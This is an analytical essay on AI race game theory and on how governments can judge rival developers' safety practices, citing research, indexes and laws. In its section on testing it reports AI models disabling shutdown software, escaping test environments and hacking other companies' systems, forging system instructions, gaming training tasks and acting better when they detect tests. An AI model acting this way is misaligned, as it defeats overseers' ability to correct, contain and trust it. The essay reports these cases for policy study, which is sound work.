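If the loss from domination is above 57.5, the first developer should go fast against any rival, even one certain to build safely. At 100, domination is as bad as catastrophe, so the rival's safety practices don't affect the expected loss, which is 52.5 with care and 44 with speed for any *r*. But if the rival speeds up in response, going fast has an expected loss of 56, more than the 52.5 with care, so even a state that considers domination as bad as catastrophe should hold back.

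Evidence that a rival is careful should reduce a government's fear of an accident but increase its fear of domination, because a careful rival is more likely to succeed. A government that wants to race because its rival is careless should become less eager to race when it learns that the rival is careful. If such evidence would not change its mind, it mainly fears domination, and better information about the rival's testing will not settle whether to race.

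*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example involving both fears. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. For someone who cared only about human survival, the choice would depend on how likely the Chinese system was to escape control. If that chance was 30%, the risk of human extinction would be 6% from holding back and 10% from going ahead. Fear of accidents alone would justify going ahead only if the chance was above 50%.

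### How close the rival is

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalizes that model and includes a two-state version of it as a special case.

In that version, each state has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system will work without a disaster. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the state with the higher performance always wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the winner's system is safe, the loser gets 1 minus the level of enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1. For example, the loser gets 0.1 if enmity is 0.9. Enmity can be high because the states hate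 each other or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser.

Suppose both states know that one leads by 0.45 and that enmity is 0.9. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard's expected payoff from losing is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so it would cut its own safety to as low as 0.05 to win. The leader's advantage of 0.45 just covers the difference between 0.5 and 0.05, so 0.5 is the most safety it can choose and still win, which leaves an even chance of disaster.

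In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 would let it build with complete safety, while a lead of 0.09 would leave a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that assumes the worst about how close its rival is will therefore give up safety it could have kept. If it led by 0.9 but planned for a lead of 0.09, it would run that 90% risk unnecessarily.

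Assuming the worst about the rival's carelessness is just as harmful in this model. A friendly rival's victory is worth nothing to a state if it is certain to end in disaster, so a state that expects this will cut its own safety as far as it would against a bitter enemy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that the better performer does not always win. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. On their scale, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when decisiveness is 6 and an 88% chance when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a little safety buys a larger chance of victory. They also compared three cases that differ in what states know about capabilities:

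- **Neither state knows any capability, even its own.** Neither can tell whether cutting corners will help, and this case is never more dangerous than the next one.
- **Each state knows only its own capability.** Strong states expect to win and can afford safety, while weak ones cut it to have a chance.
- **Both capabilities are public.** States that are far apart compete less, but states that find themselves close together cut safety sharply.

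Whether openness helps depends on how decisive the race is. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is the more dangerous of the last two cases when decisiveness is above about 6, and the safer one when it is lower. Learning a rival's true position can therefore make a race worse, a risk that the simple advice to gather more information before deciding leaves out.

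The missile gap is one of the historical examples used to illustrate the model, but it fits only loosely because the main danger of the build-up was war, not an accident during development.

During the development of the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to allow more time for calculations and tests. His colleagues found this very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the Americans' haste partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing to help the American one if he had known the Germans would fail. But Germany had surrendered before the test, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the decision to go ahead.

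In one extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, so each state benefits less from its own care and both become less careful. In another, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind less than democracies, and find that a democracy would then choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. A government that believed, even wrongly, that its rival was indifferent to disaster would have the same reason to cut its own safety.

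A race can be more dangerous when one rival is fairly close behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard gambles by cutting corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A leader that assumes the worst about such a rival and tries to keep it just behind could therefore provoke the corner-cutting it fears.

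They also found that safety improvements can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller. In the race example, suppose the rival's risk is 5% and losing to a safe rival counts as a loss of 30. The first developer then goes carefully, because its expected loss is 19.25, compared with 24.05 for going fast. The total risk of catastrophe is 5%. If researchers halve the danger of its fast route, from 20% to 10%, the expected loss from going fast falls to 17.05. The developer then switches to going fast, and the total risk rises to 8.5%.

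### Expecting the other side to race

A state may also hurry because it expects its rival to, even if neither is especially careless. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied this problem at RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

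Suppose the first country to develop AGI gains 100 and the second gains 40. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first, and otherwise the chances are even. With a shared cost of 10, the expected payoffs are:

| | Other country keeps to the baseline | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | 70 | 48 |
| **Accelerate** | 72 | 60 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. If the shared cost is 20, accelerating alone yields only 62, so a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it gets 50 by accelerating and 38 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call this version a coordination game, because both mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are stable.

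In the second game, a country should hold back if it sees less than a 40% chance that the other will accelerate. If the shared loss is 120, that threshold rises to 90%. The greater the danger, the less a country needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. A country that assumes the worst treats the other's acceleration as certain, so it accelerates however large the shared loss is.

That last result assumes that once one country accelerates, the full danger is already present, so the second can accelerate without adding to it. If the second country's acceleration raised the shared cost by more than 12, that country would do better to hold back even against a rival certain to race. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

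In the model, both countries also have the same information and judge the dangers alike. Neither can think it would build AGI more safely than the other, so the model covers a fast rival but not an unusually careless one. In a repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and those returns are good at the baseline pace. A government that always assumes its rival is about to succeed gives those returns almost no weight.

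Later work at RAND is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and possible first strikes to the model strengthens the incentives to compete. But adding shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

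Katzke and Futerman reject the Prisoner's Dilemma as a description of a race to superintelligence. The usual reason for racing is that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a state that is losing might attack to stop its rival from gaining that advantage. A system able to defeat great powers would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to.

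They call this a trust dilemma, the same kind of game as the Stag Hunt that Glaser uses for security-seeking states. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For the game to work as they describe it, a state that races alone must get 2 and one that holds back alone must get 0. Restraint is then better unless the rival is more than 89% likely to race. A government that assumes the worst will race even when the rival would probably hold back, and will get 1 or 2 instead of a likely 10.

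The payoffs are illustrative, so the 89% is not an estimate of how much trust real governments need. A state that thought it could keep control of superintelligence and survive any attack would value racing alone much more highly, which could turn the trust dilemma back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing carries none but slows a state down. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means twice as bad as a safe victory is good. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

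| | Pause if the rival pauses and the cost exceeds | Pause if the rival races and the cost exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, higher technological uncertainty** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Loser keeps 30% of the value, low technological uncertainty** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, which covers the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. When one state is well ahead, it is also possible that the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A state that assumes its rival will race faces the threshold in the second column instead of the first, so in the first row the catastrophe has to be more than five times as bad before that state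 will pause.

Both columns assume that the rival's system would be no more dangerous than the state's own if both raced. In the first row, pausing against a racing rival reduces the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. If the rival's risk is 25% instead of 15%, and its speed is the same, the total risk of catastrophe is slightly higher when the state pauses (20.4%) than when it races (20%), so pausing would not be worthwhile however bad the catastrophe. Assuming a modestly more careless rival can therefore remove the whole case for pausing alone, though not the case for pausing together.

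A pause in this model also differs from an ordinary moratorium because a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is perfectly safe. Real developers cannot be sure that extra time would remove every danger. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes to argue that people increasingly recognise the harm of losing control, but this evidence does not show whether any government rates that harm above the thresholds.

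### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a terrible shared danger need not make everyone stop. Suppose two states can deploy AGI that has an 80% chance of being safe. Safe AGI is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. A state gives up 10 to deploy, and each state would lose 500 in a catastrophe.

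The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or −70. The other can expect −100, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe without any chance of the prize. Each would therefore rather be first, even though both expect a loss. If the loss from a catastrophe were 5,000, the figures would be −970 and −1,000. The advantage of going first would still be 30, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both states.

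Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to avoid destruction, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

But the calculation compares being first with being second, and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Tan justifies this by treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race already under way, which builds the worst assumption about the rival's speed into the model. If the rival might also hold back, leaving both states with 0, a worse catastrophe becomes a reason to wait. When a catastrophe means a loss of 500, a state should wait if it sees more than a 30% chance that the rival will hold back too. When the loss is 5,000, it should wait if it sees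 more than a 3% chance.

A state that thinks its rival is more careless has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of building safely. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 500, and the state's own system has an 80% chance of being safe while its rival's has 60%. The state's expected loss from a catastrophe is 100 if it goes first and 200 if it comes second. The premium is therefore 100, and the state would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If it assumes that the rival is certain to fail, the premium rises to 400, so the states most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

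The premium should depend on how safe a state's system would be if the state hurried, not on how safe it could be with more time. If a state could reach 95% with more time but only 80% in a rush, its rushed system would be less safe than that of a rival at 85%, and the premium would be negative. Governments and companies that are proud of their safety work can easily overestimate how safe they would be in a rush, since they may have to skip that work.

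Each side can also believe that the other is the careless one. In the race example, suppose each developer would run a 5% risk of catastrophe if it went carefully and a 20% risk if it went fast. If both are careful, the total risk is 5%. But if each thinks the other's risk is 80%, and expects the other not to change speed, each will go fast to prevent a disaster, and the total risk will rise to 20%. Both have calculated expected value correctly, but a catastrophe is four times as likely because they were wrong about each other.

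### Provoking a rival that is not yet racing

Rendall and colleagues argue, without a formal model, that the United States could start a race to superintelligence by assuming that one is already under way. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on getting there first but might feel compelled to try if Americans insist that it is.

They identify three dangers in such a race: the United States might lose, the competition might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of the winning system. The race example leaves out war. If going fast also carried a 3% chance of an equally disastrous war before anyone finished, it would lower the total risk only if the rival's risk exceeded 67%, rather than 57.5%.

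Researchers disagree about how large the risk of war would be. Katzke and Futerman think that a nuclear power might attack data centres to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, or if the race inflamed a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

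The argument about provocation is strongest if China is undecided. If it is already racing as hard as it can, American restraint will not slow it down, and the lower break-even value of 46% applies. A government that does not know which is true can still estimate how likely its haste is to provoke the other side. Suppose the rival's risk is 80%, and going fast would lower the total risk from 42.5% to 38% if the rival did not react, but raise it to 47% if the rival sped up in response. Going fast is then worthwhile only if the chance of provoking the rival is below one half.

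## Finding out how carefully rivals build AI

A developer deciding whether to hurry needs some idea of how likely its rival's system is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that directly, so an outsider has to judge from what the rival publishes, how its released models behave and which of its accidents come to light. As with arms cuts, evidence of care is informative only if a careless developer would be much less likely to produce it than a careful one.

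### What outsiders can observe

| Evidence | What it can show | How easily a careless developer could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Which dangers the developer promises to test for, and how it promises to respond | Very easily, by copying a competitor's document and ignoring it |
| Independent tests of released models | How a model behaves and whether its safeguards work | With some effort, by training the model to pass well-known tests |
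| Incident reports | What went wrong and whether the developer noticed | A clean record is easy to imitate by not looking; a detailed account of one's own failure is hard to fake |
| Audits | Whether staff do what the framework promises | Easily if the developer picks a friendly auditor, with difficulty if the auditor is independent and sees internal records |
| Delayed releases | Whether the developer will give up revenue for safety | With difficulty if competitors are close behind, though delays also have commercial causes |
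| Security | Whether thieves could steal a model | Easily, because outsiders rarely have more than the developer's own description |

At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A framework has little effect unless somebody can stop a release that would violate it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

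Incident counts can mislead because a developer that watches its systems closely will find more to report. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents. The careful one notices eight and reports them all, while the careless one notices two and reports one. Comparing the reported totals would make the careless developer look eight times safer.

A delayed release is more persuasive, because the developer loses sales while its competitors catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and gave the model only to selected defenders. It released a version with more safeguards in June. A sceptic in Beijing could answer that the announcement was good publicity and that Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from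 the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI.

Security is the hardest item in the table to judge. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, so the Future of Life Institute does not grade them on it.

### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American firms. It also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control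 dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

When almost no companies publish results, a company's failure to publish reveals little about it. Suppose careful developers publish results for 10% of their models and careless ones for 2%. Someone who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless should put the chance of carelessness at 52% after a release without results, and at 17% after a release with them. The low Chinese figure is therefore a weak reason to call a particular company careless, but the few companies that do publish deserve some credit.

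Some Chinese developers are more candid in their technical papers. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, looks for admissions of trouble in papers from 2026. He reports that DeepSeek wrote that its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, had tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down internal systems. A developer can describe such failures only if it monitors for them, so the admission counts slightly in DeepSeek's favour, though the failures do not. MiniMax, another Chinese company, wrote openly about its models gaming their training tasks but did not say whether they had tried to leave their test environments.

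Colville found no admission that a model had broken out of a properly secured environment or damaged anyone else's systems, and no outside tester has produced evidence of either. This is mildly reassuring, but a Chinese company might not be free to disclose such an event. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, then removed it and said future findings would appear in state databases.

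### Who has tested Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, and weaker than DeepSeek's own figures suggested. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed the gap holding roughly steady. These results help in judging how close a rival is, but not how carefully it builds AI.

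A second evaluation, which CAISI carried out with Britain's AI Security Institute, did look at safeguards. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the main results:

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
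|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on exploiting 41 known browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws for which a model gained full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards blocked neither the exploits nor the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the results can be used to compare the models' capabilities but not their safeguards. The results do show that Moonshot released a model with some ability to attack weakly defended networks and little to stop users from directing it to do so. By late October, Concordia AI had reported that Kimi had begun to curb offensive cyber use.

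In August the American firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported this as a breakout and noted similar incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Colville, however, the testers had mistakenly left certain websites accessible, and the model went to one of them. An American official who saw only the headline would have concluded that Chinese AI escapes its tests, although the clearest mistake was the testers'. The incident still showed that the model was ready to look for answers outside its task, which developers in both countries have also reported about their own models.

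Chinese groups have also published critical results. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. It used the same public interface as any customer and took no money from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, when warned that shutdown was coming, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier DeepSeek versions in several respects.

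An American model had behaved in much the same way. In May 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. The models are well over a year apart and the tests differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the two companies, but they show that models from both countries have the same weakness.

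Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found this in several Chinese models and scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 60% on a measure of test awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Fangcun gave the same warning about DeepSeek. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, but bad behaviour is still worth taking seriously.

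### Chinese surveys of the risk

Concordia AI runs a platform that scores leading Chinese and foreign models for risk. An early edition, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reported that the highest risk score of any model had risen within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Risk scores for DeepSeek's, MiniMax's and Alibaba's Qwen models rose at first and then fell, at least in cyber offence, which suggests that Chinese developers can reduce their models' risks when they try.

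In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, soon after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has its own framework covering seven areas of danger, including cyber offence, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In each area, a yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks a risk that nobody should tolerate. A model below the yellow line needs only routine monitoring, while one between the lines needs stronger protections and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed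 a red line. Models have become much more capable since, so the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026. The framework also does not bind the companies that build the models.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese AI safety research has grown quickly, according to Concordia's database. In 2023 it recorded about two papers a month, and by the middle of 2026 the monthly figure had reached 50–60. But papers show what researchers know, and companies under pressure to release may not put much of it into practice. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent groups have almost no money, partly because of the rules on Chinese philanthropy, and that the government therefore has to lead. Foreign funders or Beijing could fix a shortage of money more easily than indifference.

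### What China's rules require

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says that the Cyberspace Administration of China has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and that developers there are liable for harm their systems cause. Americans who favour racing often assume that Chinese developers face no restraints, which Graylin calls one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI.

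These checks are a real burden, but they mostly don't address the risk of losing control of a system. Graylin says that officials look at a model's political messaging as well as its safety. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to what the Chinese state means by "safety." SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks from a model's capabilities, so a company could satisfy the censors with a model that helps attackers break into networks.

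Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab studied more than 6,000 entries in China's registers of AI services. The registers list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one entry. Officials generally cannot use the registers to track updates, so a developer could pass the registration check once and then change its model a great deal. The registers also leave out systems that companies use only internally, Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape*.

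Beijing can make companies give up a product. Under a rule in force since 15 July 2026, platforms hosting companion chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users must file security assessments. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create such chatbots before the deadline, according to AI Under Heaven. If the government required tests for dangerous capabilities, the large companies would probably comply.

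Whether it will decide this is uncertain. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. But the national AI safety framework now lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities as risks. In February 2026 a state-backed tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, expanded its benchmark to cover frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the academy's assessments as open to companies that register, so those with the most to hide can choose not to register. On 30 September the scientist Zeng Yi said in a newspaper for Party officials that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it.

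Since 2025, Chinese organisations have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Officials in Beijing may therefore know far more about accidents at Chinese laboratories than anyone in Washington. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the Chinese government takes AI risk seriously. But its conduct during COVID-19 suggests that it would hide a major incident, according to Trivium's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

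### How American developers look from Beijing

A Chinese official studying American developers would have much more to read. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, graded it.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
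| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The five American-owned companies score 1.78 on average and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between those averages, so a government that assumes all American companies are equally careful will badly misjudge at least one of them. No company scored above D+ for its preparations against extreme risks, and several American companies have weakened their promises to pause, partly by making them depend on what competitors do.

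The index probably overrates companies that publish a lot. The institute relies mainly on public documents, which it assumes are truthful, and admits that it struggles to tell secrecy from bad practice. Four of the five American companies answered its questionnaire, compared with one of the three Chinese ones. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the graders an explanation of Chinese regulation, but none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework.

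American incidents would worry a Chinese reader more than the grades. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Colville notes that Hugging Face made this public before OpenAI published its own account. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents involving its agents. A suspicious official could conclude that the Americans are losing control of their systems. A more generous one could reply that careless companies would have disclosed less, though OpenAI deserves only part of that credit because Hugging Face disclosed the incident first.

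European regulators may soon provide a less biased account. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. According to "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026), the Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

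The American government's statements would not reassure Beijing either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably pursue the goals people intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this statement as an example of how talk of a race erodes caution. If an equally senior Chinese official had said it, Americans would surely cite it as proof that China was reckless.

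### What new American laws will reveal

Three states are replacing some voluntary disclosure with legal duties. The Paypers (November 2026), in "New York RAISE Act", and Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", describe the main terms:

| Law | From when | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days |
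| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits, the first that any state has required |

The frameworks will be public, but they are the easiest evidence to imitate. The incident reports would be more useful to an outsider, but under SB 53 they go first to California's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Beijing might learn how many serious incidents American developers had without learning which developers had them.

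Outsiders could learn the most from the Illinois audits, because an auditor can compare what a company promised with what its staff did. The audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditors and how much of their findings becomes public. Until the first audits in 2028, a foreign government will mostly have to rely on the companies' own statements, backed by the threat of penalties. In New York the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

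State laws on commercial developers also won't show Beijing much about classified work, but they reveal more than anything that helps Washington judge Chinese developers. If Beijing is hurrying partly because it fears American carelessness, credible evidence of care is in America's interest, even if it also makes an American success look more likely. Some Americans will still see this disclosure as a one-sided gift to a rival.

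### The dispute over China's aims

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and the physicist Michael Hochberg think that more information about Chinese safety practices would change little. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China wants a world order at odds with American interests and would cheat on any agreement to limit AI. They expect Americans to comply because US courts enforce treaties, but they think Party officials would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China is also behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same model can draft both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They conclude that the United States should cut off China's access to chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

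Their warning about verification is serious. Their claim about Beijing's plans fits less well with events in autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American laboratories to slow frontier AI development. A government that hoped to speed ahead while its rivals slowed down should have welcomed this. Instead, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China. The episode doesn't settle the question, because Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, which gave Beijing a separate reason to object.

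Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about China's aims, it does not follow that Chinese developers are careless or that hurrying would make the United States safer.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that there is no AI race to win, because AI has no finish line and knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If Arbel and Tokson are right that no lead lasts, hurrying offers little protection from a careless rival. Governments that treat development as a race may also create the security dilemma they think they are responding to.

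The main exception would be AI that improves itself fast enough to make a small lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen because they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the improvement. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models now speed up their own research. These claims make the exception harder to dismiss than it was a few years ago, though they don't show that a lead would be permanent.

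Graylin adds that China is mainly trying to spread good-enough AI through its economy, aiming for about 70% adoption within four or five years. He thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American ambition to build general intelligence first. But even one might cause a catastrophe, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that his company's goal is superintelligence. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, calls it an open question whether China prefers its approach or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If the shortage is the reason, China's priorities could change once it has more chips.

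American policy may not depend much on which reading is right. Qian, now at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that perceived threats matter more than measured capabilities. Such a government has no estimate of its rival that could persuade it to slow down. Analysts showed the same fault when they treated a failed search for weapons as proof of concealment.

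### What remains hidden

The tests described here covered only models that the testers could access. A developer could be careful with the product it sells and careless with the stronger, unreleased system it uses to write its code.

Military projects are even harder to observe. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with an annex on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Some of the report's evidence is in a classified annex, which the public cannot assess. Z.ai and Alibaba deny American allegations of military ties. In the United States, Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. If a developer's chief executive does not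 know this, a foreign government probably does not either.

The evidence therefore supports a range of estimates for each developer rather than one figure for a country. The overall risk also depends heavily on secret projects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a catastrophe would follow in 20–40% of cases if one of China's known developers won the race, and that there is a 30% chance that the winner would be a secret project about which outsiders know nothing. The overall risk could then be as low as 14% if the secret project were perfectly safe, or as high as 58% if it were certain to cause a catastrophe.

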